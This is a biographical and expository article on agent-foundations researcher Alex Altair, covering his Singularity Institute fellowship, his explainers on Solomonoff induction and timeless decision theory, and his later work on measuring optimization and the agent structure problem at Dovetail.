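# Alex Altair: from LessWrong explainers to Dovetail Research

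## Career and institutions, 2010 to 2026

Alex Altair is an independent researcher in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that looks for formal definitions of agents and for theorems about how they behave. He and Alfred Harwood, who trained as a physicist, lead Dovetail, a small group that works on those questions and brings newcomers into the field. Altair became known on the online forum LessWrong in 2012, when he finished a tutorial on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. For nearly nine years between the tutorial and Dovetail, he mostly did other things.

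An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, typically using a model of its world. Altair compares the theory he hopes for with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which made precise what it means to compute something. Nobody has such a theory of agents. Some researchers in the field ask how an ideal agent ought to choose, some ask which systems count as agents, and others ask how one could design an agent that is safe or limited in principle. According to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, people who think powerful AI threatens human survival think so because of conceptual arguments that are too imprecise to show anyone how to proceed safely, so Dovetail wants to make those arguments formal.

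Much of this work developed in two closely linked places, the forum LessWrong and the nonprofit Singularity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. It also became a main venue for discussing the dangers of AI, and agent foundations researchers still post much of their work there instead of sending it to journals. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, was concerned with the same dangers and was based in Berkeley, California, by the time Altair worked there. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it went on to promote agent foundations as a research agenda. Altair dates his arrival in this community to around 2010.

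### The Singularity Institute, 2012 to 2013

In 2012 the institute, under its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference whose speakers that year included Daniel Kahneman and Peter Norvig. It was also spinning off the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) as a second nonprofit and trying to publish more research, which its August 2011 strategic plan had put among its top priorities.

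Muehlhauser reviewed that plan a year later in MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He ticked off all four of its priorities but thought the institute was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be", largely because launching CFAR had taken so much effort. He reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined, though a month later the institute described these papers as "forthcoming", a weaker claim. Donors had given $150,000 in July, backers had matched it, and Muehlhauser said part of the $300,000 would go towards a larger research team.

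The same August newsletter lists Altair as a "Visiting Fellow" who had written the Solomonoff tutorial with Muehlhauser. The next issue, MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), announced two new research fellows: Altair, who would work full-time at the Berkeley headquarters, and Kaj Sotala, who would work from Helsinki. Sotala's job was to write papers on the strategy of AI risk. Altair's was "making the investigation of Friendly Artificial Intelligence more mathematically rigorous". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Altair had already started a paper on timeless decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places.

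Altair was a junior hire. The September issue's list of eight people thanked for their recent research includes Sotala but not Altair. His one finished piece for the institute was a tutorial.

These newsletters repeatedly use the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", though they date from months before the institute took that name. Somebody evidently put the new name into the old text later but missed the abbreviations, because the heading above Altair's appointment still reads "SI Hires Two New Researchers". Altair is therefore right to call himself a former MIRI fellow, though the organisation was still called the Singularity Institute when it hired him.

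Other people did the mathematics that changed the institute's direction. In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz spent a week on a puzzle about AI systems that modify themselves. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. If the successor also acts on proofs, the first AI has to trust those proofs, and if both use the same formal system, it has to trust that whatever this system proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system that can express arithmetic cannot prove this about itself in general. The four researchers found a way around a related result, Tarski's theorem of 1936 that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. They gave sentences probabilities instead of truth values, and showed that a language can describe its own probabilities to within an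 arbitrarily small error. MIRI released an early version of the paper on 22 March 2013, with Christiano as lead author, and hoped it would lead to a way around Löb's theorem too. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on the draft within hours.

That reception made an impression on Muehlhauser, who wrote in April that mathematics gets academic traction much more quickly than philosophy or technological forecasting. On 11 April 2013, about 50 people came to a party in San Francisco for the institute's new name and its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. Muehlhauser said this had been the goal for roughly a decade, so the staff's daily work changed more in 2013 than the institute's purpose did.

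The institute had hired Altair more or less to do technical research, half a year before it reorganised around that work, but he seems to have left by the time of the relaunch. When MIRI announced his decision theory paper in April 2013, it said that he had written it "during his time as a research fellow", so his full-time fellowship lasted about eight months at most. The announcement doesn't give a date or reason for his departure. The April newsletter includes a warm farewell to the institute's executive assistant, whose full-time post was no longer needed after the move to technical research, but doesn't mention Altair. That may only mean that he had left some time before.

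### Software and a space station, 2013 to 2021

There is little evidence about the next several years. Altair wrote in 2025 that he had worked at several companies and never in academia, but he named no employers and gave no dates. Happenstance's *Alex Altair*, a profile compiled by software from web pages, lists two job titles, data engineer and software engineer, and an intensive web development course. Such profiles can combine details about two different people, so this one is best treated as a lead, though it is consistent with Altair's own account.

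In *The International Space Station and an Attempt at Agile Museum Development* (2019), a post on the space blog Altair Space, a software developer describes his idea of building a replica of the International Space Station that people could walk around in. He had the idea at dinner on 23 May 2018, shortly before the station was due to pass overhead. The friend he was eating with wondered if the station was huge and insanely expensive.

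His answer came from his trade, software development. Developers who have little money and don't know what their users want often start with a "minimum viable product", the smallest version that still does the essential thing, and use people's reactions to decide what to build next. The first version he thought of was plywood corridors with life-size posters of the station's panels on the walls, for a few hundred dollars. He later gave that up, partly because he would eventually have had to scrap the plywood and start again.

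The plan that replaced it copied the real station's modular construction. Space shuttles carried most of the station into orbit one module at a time, so he could build a single module, the American laboratory Destiny. The inside of such a module is largely made up of wardrobe-sized racks, standardized so that astronauts can swap them. He could therefore start with one rack, fill it with interactive exhibits and rent it to museums or schools, and it might eventually fit into a full replica. He built a frame over a couple of weekends. Then he left his job, and a few months later he decided to work on the museum full time. At least one period of software work must therefore have ended between the second half of 2018 and October 2019.

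The museum project had little money. In Altair Space's *How you can help*, Altair appeals for volunteers in the San Francisco Bay Area and for advice on grants, fabrication and dealing with NASA. He had not registered a nonprofit, repeatedly struggled to find an affordable workshop, and had more time than money for building. It is unclear how far the project got after that. It does not appear in the short biography he later wrote for Dovetail.

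The Alex Altair who writes the space blog Altair Space is very probably the Dovetail researcher, though neither the blog nor the Dovetail biography mentions the work described in the other. The blog's *About* gives his name and adds that he believes in "embracing an intricate understanding of reality", a phrase that would fit on LessWrong. The region and profession also match, and Happenstance lists posts from the blog alongside the researcher's essays on entropy.

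For 2020, the same profile lists a short story from April and a technical guide to an online gathering. These suggest that he was still writing but don't show what he was doing for work. Nothing comparable turns up for 2021.

### Return to research, 2022 to 2026

Altair returned to research at the beginning of 2022, this time on his own. In the agenda he published the following year, he compared the stage and scope of his work to starting a PhD, but without an adviser or teammates. Early in 2025 he said he had been doing research for three years. Both times he treated 2022 as the start of his research career, leaving out his months as a fellow at the Singularity Institute ten years earlier.

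In the first year, Altair wrote at least one substantial piece, *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022). He had been studying optimization, the steering of a system into a small, preferred region of the states it could have reached, and decided he needed to understand entropy first. He found the textbooks and popular accounts so poor that he wrote his own introduction. The post appeared on 20 October 2022, according to the index of posts in LessWrong's *Entropy*. In it, he warns readers that he is not an expert in any of the fields it draws on.

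At some point he was also a scholar at MATS, a programme that pairs people who want to enter AI safety research with established researchers. The initials originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran the early rounds. The announcement *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) invited applications by 15 May for a summer in Berkeley, with answers to questions set by each mentor. Mentors included Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth. It was the second round and the first large one. MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, a profile of another alumnus, reports 31 scholars and 7 mentors that summer, with five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. MATS now describes the programme as a 10-week fellowship covering AI alignment, transparency and security.

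Altair doesn't say what year he attended MATS, but it was probably 2022. In his entropy post that October, he thanks Wentworth, who was a mentor that summer, and Ryan Kidd, who has co-directed MATS. This isn't conclusive, because both knew plenty of people outside the programme and could have commented on the post without Altair having attended.

In 2024, after MATS, Altair led a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers join small research teams. Harwood became interested in agent foundations at the camp that January. Altair then began paying people to work with him. For a while the effort had no name. In *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, he responded to an overview of the field that listed his work as "Altair agent foundations". He wrote that he was now calling it "Dovetail research", though he had not yet used the name publicly, and asked for that label because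 people might search for it later in the year. He has since said that he wants a research agenda to define the group and does not want to be its visible focus.

On Dovetail's *Contributors* page, as of May 2025, Altair introduces himself as "an independent agent foundations researcher currently leading the Dovetail research group". He covers the rest of his career in one sentence, which mentions that he dropped out of college twice, held a fellowship at MIRI, took part in MATS and led research at AI Safety Camp. The sentence gives no dates and leaves out his software jobs. The leadership details are out of date, since the page names Altair as leader and lists Harwood only as a contributor. Altair has since described himself and Harwood as running the Dovetail fellowship together, and as of late 2026 they lead the group jointly.

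## The explainers of 2012 and 2013

Altair's tutorial and his decision theory paper both explain existing research without claiming a new result. The tutorial covers Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, and the paper covers Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

### Solomonoff induction

On 1 December 2011 Muehlhauser posted half a tutorial, *Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2011), on LessWrong and asked, "Who wants to be a hero and finish this thing?" The tutorial simplified earlier ones by the AI researcher Shane Legg. It explained algorithms, Occam's razor and Bayes' theorem, then stopped roughly where it reached Solomonoff's own ideas. The remaining headings had only bracketed notes on what to write. Altair wrote the missing half, which was harder, and published the finished article, *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2012), on 11 July 2012.

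Muehlhauser had promised "an exact recipe for finding truth", and a commenter objected that nobody can prove such a thing about our world without knowing its underlying mathematics. Altair also toned the promise down to "the closest thing we've found so far".

Suppose a computer prints 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people would bet on 9 next, because the program seems to be listing odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 1, 3, 5, 7, followed by 33. Infinitely many rules fit any finite list, so the data alone can't determine the next number. Occam's razor favours the simplest rule, but applying it requires a way to measure simplicity. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, doesn't help here because it needs a starting probability, or "prior", for every hypothesis and doesn't supply one.

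Altair's tutorial builds up Solomonoff's answer in steps. The first is to write all the observations as one string of 0s and 1s. The next is to list every possible explanation of that string, which Turing machines make possible in principle. Alan Turing described these simple computers in 1936. Each reads and writes bits on tapes according to a fixed, finite set of rules. He proved that one of them, the universal Turing machine, can imitate all the others if its input starts with a few bits that set it up to do so. In Altair's example, the bits 1011000 make the universal machine square numbers. If they are followed by 101010, which is 42 in binary, the output is 42 squared. Every algorithm therefore corresponds to some input string for the universal machine. These strings serve as the hypotheses, and they include any algorithm that could have produced the data.

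The method then runs all of the programs, keeps those whose output begins with the observed data, and gives each a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits. Altair asks the reader to imagine someone producing the true program by flipping a coin for each bit, so that every extra bit halves the probability. One of his sample programs, 01001101, has 8 bits and a weight of 1/256. A 34-bit program that fits the same data has a weight of 1/2^34, or about 1 in 17 billion. The shorter program therefore starts with 2^26 (about 67 million) times the weight of the longer one. The method still keeps the longer program because the next observation might eliminate the shorter one.

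The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the combined weight of the surviving programs that output a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the survivors. One reader complained that the article introduced Bayes' theorem at length and then didn't use it in the method, since a program either matches the data or doesn't. Altair more or less agreed. He said he probably wouldn't have included the theorem if he had written the article from scratch, but that the updating does happen, when one rescales the remaining weights after each elimination. The same reader wondered how the method could represent a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Another commenter answered that a family of programs can do it, each containing one possible sequence of tosses. Together they have about as much weight as a single probabilistic hypothesis would.

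No ordinary computer, however fast, can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The list of programs is infinite, and some programs run forever without printing anything. No general procedure can identify all of those (the halting problem), so there is no sure way to know when to give up on a program. Perfect chess, by contrast, might take longer than the lifetime of the universe to compute, but a fast enough computer could do it in principle. A commenter on Muehlhauser's draft had asked for this distinction between slow and impossible. Altair explains the halting problem, but his introduction still makes Solomonoff induction sound merely slow.

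The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. Altair replies that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that translates between them, so the choice matters less as data accumulate. That's true, but the fixed number can be arbitrarily large, and real data sets are often small. Another commenter on the draft imagined a psychologist who gives 400 people a survey of ten questions, each with eight possible answers. The results come to 12,000 bits, which the commenter thought was small compared with the length of the translating program, so the choice of machine would largely decide which explanation looked simplest.

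The last technical limit in the tutorial concerns sequences that no Turing machine can produce. Altair wrote that Solomonoff induction would converge to such a sequence without ever predicting it exactly. A reader correctly called this false. For any predictor, one can construct a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the predictor gives the higher probability, and no amount of data will improve its guesses. Altair's other point, that no program can predict all of a sequence that no program can produce, holds up better.

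Several readers had a more basic difficulty. They didn't see why a shorter program should be more likely to be the true one, and the coin-flip story seems to assume that it is. One commenter replied by counting duplicates. Suppose that all programs have the same length N and are equally likely. If a program finishes its work after n bits, the remaining bits make no difference, so 2^(N−n) of the 2^N programs do the same thing. Their share of the total is 2^−n, which is Solomonoff's weight. This explains where the number comes from, but not why random typing should be a good model of how the world got its laws.

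Another commenter quoted Legg, who points out that nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many hypotheses, because the total would exceed 1. If the hypotheses are ordered by complexity, their probabilities must eventually fall towards zero. But Legg adds that the same is true of any ordering, so the argument gives no special support to ordering them by program length.

A third reply is that the weights lead to few mistakes, whether or not simple theories are more likely to be true. Suppose that a program of n bits generates the data, and that a predictor always bets on the next bit with more weight behind it. Every wrong bet eliminates at least half of the surviving weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−n, because the true program always survives, so there can be at most n wrong bets. This is the best of the three replies because it requires only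 that some program generates the data, though n still depends on the choice of machine.

The article received more than 150 points from LessWrong's voters, compared with 14 for Muehlhauser's draft, and other posts on the site were still linking to it in 2024. One reader called it "a model of clarity and good writing". An example about an enemy soldier contains a mistake that was already in Muehlhauser's half. The reader starts out 85% confident that the man is not a sniper, but a section later is 85% confident that he is.

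### Timeless decision theory

The second explainer, Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), is about choosing instead of predicting. MIRI announced it on 19 April 2013, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv ten years later. It condenses Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which is more than a hundred pages long.

"Newcomblike" refers to a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor with an excellent record shows you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take both or only the opaque one. If the predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you an extra $1,000, but people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million.

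Yudkowsky describes how the puzzle split decision theory in two. Evidential theorists say you should do whatever you would be glad to hear you had done, so they take one box. Causal theorists say you should do whatever you expect to have good effects, so they take both. Altair's paper presents these two theories and Yudkowsky's as three ways of altering the same diagram, a causal Bayesian network. Each node in the network stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. One node is the agent's decision. For each action a, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome o by P(o|a), the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The theories disagree only about how to get P(o|a):

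- An agent that follows **evidential decision theory (EDT)** leaves the network as it is. It treats its own action as a piece of news, which may reveal something about the action's causes.
- An agent that follows **causal decision theory (CDT)** first cuts every arrow that leads into the decision node. Its action then reveals nothing about its causes.
- An agent that follows **timeless decision theory (TDT)** adds a node for the output of its own decision algorithm and draws arrows from there to every place where that algorithm runs. It treats the new node as its decision, cuts any arrows leading into it, and then calculates as a CDT agent would.

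Altair uses toxoplasmosis to argue against EDT. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* lives mainly in cats but also infects many people. In his example, it makes people fonder of cats and sometimes makes them ill. The agent gets a small benefit s from adoring cats and would suffer a large loss B from the symptoms. Adoring cats doesn't cause the infection, so the agent should adore them.

An EDT agent may not. Write C for adoring cats, N for having the symptoms, and ¬C for not adoring cats. Adoring cats then has an expected utility of s − P(N|C)B, and not adoring them has −P(N|¬C)B. The agent adores cats only if

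s/B > P(N|C) − P(N|¬C).

As an invented example, suppose s is 1, B is 100, and 10% of cat lovers have symptoms, compared with 5% of other people. Then s/B is 0.01 and the difference on the right is 0.05, so the agent gives up cats to avoid bad news about a parasite, even though it already either has the parasite or doesn't. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the parasite to the decision. The probability of symptoms is then the same either way, so adoring cats has the higher expected utility, by s. A TDT agent does the same, since the parasite isn't running its decision algorithm.

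Philosophers usually make this point with a story in which a single cause makes people both smoke and get cancer. Altair avoided it because readers know that smoking does cause cancer and find that hard to set aside. But defenders of EDT have a reply that the paper doesn't discuss, called the "tickle defense". Roughly, an agent that feels fond of cats has already learned the bad news from that feeling, so acting on it reveals nothing more. Yudkowsky mentions this defense and adds that its own proponents think it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he would consider another failure.

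CDT does badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Altair suggests utilities of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating against a defector. A CDT agent cuts the arrows into its decision, so it treats the other player's probability of cooperating as a fixed q. Cooperating is then worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and defecting is worth 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so two CDT agents both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

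To do better, an agent needs some reason to connect two decisions that have no influence on each other. Altair gives one in a story adapted from Yudkowsky. Mayan engineers build a calculator out of cords and pegs while mapmakers in Song Dynasty China automate the abacus, and both groups multiply 758,439 by 990,452. The two civilisations have had no contact, so the outputs are independent in an ordinary causal network, and someone using it who sees an odd third digit in China would still give even odds on the third digit in Mexico. This is clearly wrong if both machines work. Adding a shared physical cause doesn't help, because once you know the state of both machines, knowing that cause doesn't improve your predictions of their outputs. Yudkowsky's solution is to add a "logical node", which stands for the answer to the multiplication and has an arrow to each output.

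A TDT agent treats its own decision as another such answer. If the other player runs the same algorithm, one logical node determines both choices, so the agent compares a world where both cooperate with a world where both defect. It gets 3 in the first and 2 in the second, so it cooperates. If it knows the other player will cooperate no matter what, it defects and gets 4.

Altair gives no exact cut-off for how similar the other player must be for cooperation to be the better choice, but his utilities imply one. Suppose the other player's choice matches the agent's with probability p, whichever way the agent chooses. Cooperating is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and defecting is worth 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p > 0.75. This threshold follows from simple arithmetic and is not a result from the paper. Altair remarks that it often seems reasonable to put the chance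 of an opponent cooperating, if you do, above 0.5. With these utilities, a chance above 0.5 isn't always enough, since at p = 0.6 the agent expects 2.2 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting.

Altair writes in the abstract that TDT "consistently wins" on Newcomblike problems, but later admits that deciding where to put logical nodes, and with what probabilities, "is not yet an algorithmic process". This is a large gap in a paper that compares algorithms. In the worked examples, a person has noticed that two things compute the same answer and drawn the arrow, after which the rest is routine. So the paper shows that TDT wins if somebody supplies the right network. It works through TDT's choice in only one dilemma, leaving Newcomb's original problem to Yudkowsky. Altair also concedes in a footnote that the paper's standard for a correct choice rests partly on intuition.

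Altair lists the missing pieces. Nobody had a general way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, or to derive a causal network that includes the agent itself from raw data. Other researchers had written programs that read each other's source code and cooperate. One of these programs cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and a version of Löb's theorem ensures that two copies of it cooperate. But it also cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, where a TDT agent would defect, so Altair didn't count it as TDT. Nobody yet knew whether TDT could be written as a program of this kind.

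MIRI called the paper "more succinct" and "more precise in its formulation" than Yudkowsky's, and recommended it as an introduction for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Anyone who wanted to develop the theory still had to read Yudkowsky, whose paper covered more. People went on to use the recommended paper as an introduction, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Timeless decision theory* lists it first under further reading. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites it for the view that identical agents should cooperate, but credits the underlying idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

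### The move to functional decision theory

TDT didn't remain the preferred theory. According to LessWrong's entry, it loses on a problem called "counterfactual mugging". Someone trustworthy tosses a coin, it comes up tails, and they ask you for a small sum. Had it come up heads, they would have given you a large prize, but only if you were the sort of person who pays on tails. Before the toss, you would want to be that sort of person. A TDT agent takes the tails into account before deciding, sees nothing to gain by paying, and refuses. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai had already proposed updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a policy for all possible observations in advance and sticks to it.

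In March 2017 MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced functional decision theory (FDT) as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell the agent to ask which output of its decision function would have the best result, instead of which physical act would. They keep the idea behind Altair's logical nodes and the example of two distant calculators. According to LessWrong, FDT is a framework that leaves open whether the agent should choose before or after taking its observations into account. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

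The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for another journal, which rejected it. He explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and one of them concerns what Altair had left open. To weigh an option it won't take, an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that Newcomb's box is both full and empty. Schwarz knew of no good model for such suppositions. Three years before FDT, Soares and Fallenstein had reported that no fully satisfactory formalization existed.

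Schwarz also made up a case in which FDT seems to do badly. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and is better off.

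Heighn replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that the case is unfair because it punishes people for following FDT, not for what they decide. The objection has some force, because Schwarz fixes the father's theory and lets only the son's vary. If fathers always followed the same theory as their sons, a causal father would have stayed childless, and there would be no causal son to do better. But Schwarz can answer that the son does exist, whatever he now decides, and that a theory of choice should start from that fact.

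## The research programme and views since 2022

When Altair returned to research, he went back to a question from his time at the Singularity Institute: what optimization is and how to measure it. He did not return to decision theory. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he lists functional decision theory and game theory among the topics he leaves alone, because MIRI has covered them fairly thoroughly and they have never interested him much.

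### Measuring optimization

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. You rank the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes the usual example from LessWrong's wiki. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the system has achieved log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimization.

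Altair tried to make this more rigorous in *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, published on LessWrong on 24 November 2012, when he was a new research fellow. He got stuck on how to define what would have happened without the optimizer, which the measure needs as a baseline. One can imagine a boxed AI doing nothing, but it's not obvious what that would mean for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. Altair replied that random output can be much worse than none, since a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still.

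It also bothered him that a ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so he switched to expected utility and asked how fast it was rising. He thought a steady optimizer should make expected utility grow exponentially, so he divided its rate of change by its current level. But utilities have no natural zero, and adding the same constant to all of them changes Altair's number without changing what the agent prefers. For example, if expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 a minute, his number is 0.1. Adding 90 to every utility lowers it to 0.01, even though the agent is doing the same things.

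Altair saw the problem of the missing zero and argued in a post that there might be a real zero, the point where an optimizer has no resources left and can't do anything. Few readers took up the idea. The post got 8 points, and one reader, who had written *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), called it a "promising attempt" that looked inconclusive. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) names Altair as someone who ran into the problem, and calls any definition with a missing zero "very questionable".

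When he returned to the subject ten years later, he began with entropy. His *Introduction to abstract entropy* defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits you need to single it out from all the others. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 states, so it takes about 65 bits to specify a random one. By his count, only 12 states are one move away from solved, so if you know the cube is in one of those, you need only about 3.6 bits. Ordered states have low entropy because there are few of them. The same arithmetic applies to optimization, where a smaller target takes more bits to hit.

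In March 2023 he posted two unfinished drafts, explaining that he had been working on the project too long and that the world was moving too quickly. *Draft introduction to optimization* drops utilities and returns to Yudkowsky's ranking. If p(x) is the probability of getting a state at least as good as x, then x has log2(1/p(x)) bits of "absolute optimization", and a system that moves from x to y has gained log2(p(x)/p(y)) bits of "relative optimization".

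One of his examples ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. The chance of at least one head is 7/8, so a result with one head has 0.19 bits. The chance of three heads is 1/8, so that result has 3 bits. Going from one head to three adds log2(7), or about 2.8 bits.

The probabilities now serve the purpose that "without the optimizer" served in 2012, and Altair admits that there isn't always an objective way to choose them. He imagines landing probes on a foggy planet covered in craters. If you don't know about the craters, you are surprised when the probes roll towards each other and gather in a few places, so this counts as a lot of optimization. If you do know about them, you roughly expect this, so it counts as little.

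Altair intends a crater to count as an optimizer in this framework. In a comment, he said he holds "pretty strongly" that optimization and agents are different. Optimization only requires a state to move up an ordering. Agents have to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and for that they need a utility function. Suppose you like cake better than bread and bread better than nothing. That ranking is enough to tell whether your lunch is improving, but to decide whether to swap your bread for a coin toss between cake and nothing, you also need to know how much better cake is. Since agents are a special kind of optimizer, Altair wanted to understand the general case first.

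Not everyone else working on the problem was convinced. *Optimisation measures* (2023) reports Altair's case for orderings but also lists the possibility that utility functions are already the right concept. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that ranks can't be added, so with only an ordering you can judge a sequence of states by its best, worst or median member but not by its total. The post suggests Altair's measures as one possible solution, presumably because bits are ordinary numbers and can be added.

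An older objection is harder to answer. In 2012, a commenter compared finding the number that completes a sum with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. The odds of guessing right can be the same, so both count for the same number of bits, even though subtraction is trivial and the logic problem can be extremely hard. Altair's version doesn't account for this difference in difficulty either.

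The other draft, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, deals with a standard puzzle about bottle caps. A cap keeps water in a bottle, which is an unlikely place for water to stay, but few people would call the cap an optimizer. Altair proposes subtracting the change that an average starting state would undergo anyway. A commenter thought this missed the point, and that a cap isn't an optimizer because it stops working once you change its surroundings.

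Altair does discuss that kind of robustness in the draft, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Patterns called glider guns keep producing small moving shapes called gliders. One could flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. The optimizer is more or less where flipping a cell ruins the output. He hadn't done this calculation but wrote that he would love to.

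### The agent structure problem

The agent structure problem, in Altair's version, is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the parts of one: a world model, a planning module and some representation of its values. An object can roll downhill without any knowledge of the hill, but a system that succeeds in many different environments seems to need more. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant raised the problem within agent foundations in a short post in 2019. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, made it better known and offered a bounty for progress.

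Dovetail's *Agent* gives an informal argument that an agent must at least have a world model. Suppose turning left leads to the goal in one environment and away from it in another. A system that reliably reaches the goal in both has to find out which environment it is in, so it must hold some information about its surroundings.

Turning this into a theorem is much harder. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which Altair posted in April 2024, starts from policies, meaning any rules for turning observations into actions. You run every policy in every environment of some class, throw out the ones that do badly, and look at what remains.

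Some of the surviving policies may be nothing like agents. If the environments are all mazes without loops, "stay against the left wall" always works, so the environments have to be more varied. A table listing the right action for every possible series of observations would also do well, without any planning. But with one yes-or-no observation per step, the table needs about a million rows to cover every series of 20 steps and about 10^30 for 100. Altair therefore limits the length of the policy's description, which should rule such tables out.

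Altair would like to prove, roughly, that if a policy has a description of at most n bits and comes within δ of ideal performance after running for time t, then its degree of agent structure is at least 1 − ε(t, δ, n). On this scale, a lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent scores 1. Ideally, ε shrinks towards zero as the policy runs for longer and gets closer to ideal performance. Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he hasn't defined most of the terms. The biggest gap is the scale, since the whole result depends on how agent structure is measured.

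A proof would be useful because developers can measure a trained system's performance much more easily than they can see how it works. They could use its size, running time and performance to calculate the minimum degree to which it must be agent-like. This could show that a system is at least partly an agent, but not that it isn't one.

Altair says a disproof would be just as exciting. It would mean that some systems could do well in a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail concludes that these systems would be less dangerous, and that having safe and useful designs would reduce the incentive to build risky ones. This doesn't quite follow, because Dovetail's page about agents describes the dangerous thing as whatever strongly optimizes the world across many environments, and a system that did so without agent structure would still fit that description.

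Altair worked on the problem at AI Safety Camp in the first quarter of 2024, leading a team of six: Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Mateusz Bagiński, Amaury Lorin and Alfred Harwood. They worked a few hours a week, and the project was too short to find and prove a theorem. They looked for related literature and tried to work out what it could mean mathematically for a policy to have structure or for one thing to be a model of another. The project led to Altair's April post and a mostly conceptual one by a participant, *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*.

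*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains an existing partial result, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Roughly, if a controller reduces the disorder of its environment by some number of bits more than any blind controller could, it must have at least that many bits of information about the environment. Even a thermostat has information about its room, so the theorem falls far short of showing that a controller has a world model and a planner.

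### The 2023 agenda

Altair hesitated to publish his agenda because he thought people might read it as a promise to do specific things and get results. He calls deconfusion the only principle behind his choices. In practice, this means explaining a concept to other people, which exposes gaps in his own understanding, and looking for a formal definition that fits a set of examples. These include a ball rolling down a hill, the bottle cap, a gas at equilibrium, evolution, humans and the entire universe. Once a definition gives sensible results for these, he can try to prove theorems with it.

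His main tools are probability, computability theory (including the Solomonoff induction he had explained in 2012) and dynamical systems, the mathematics of states that change over time. He knew almost nothing about dynamical systems when he started, and he put his mathematical level at about halfway through the first semester of graduate school. His instinct is to "learn all math" before doing any research, so he makes himself wait to study a field until he has needed it several times.

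Altair wants his ideas to apply to machine learning eventually, but he doesn't train neural networks or prove theorems about particular designs, since far more people already do that. He leaves out the brain because he doubts anyone will work out much about it soon, and compares it to nutrition, which he considers a nearly impossible science. He would run experiments if he thought they would help, but in 2023 his only reason to run them would have been that scientists are supposed to.

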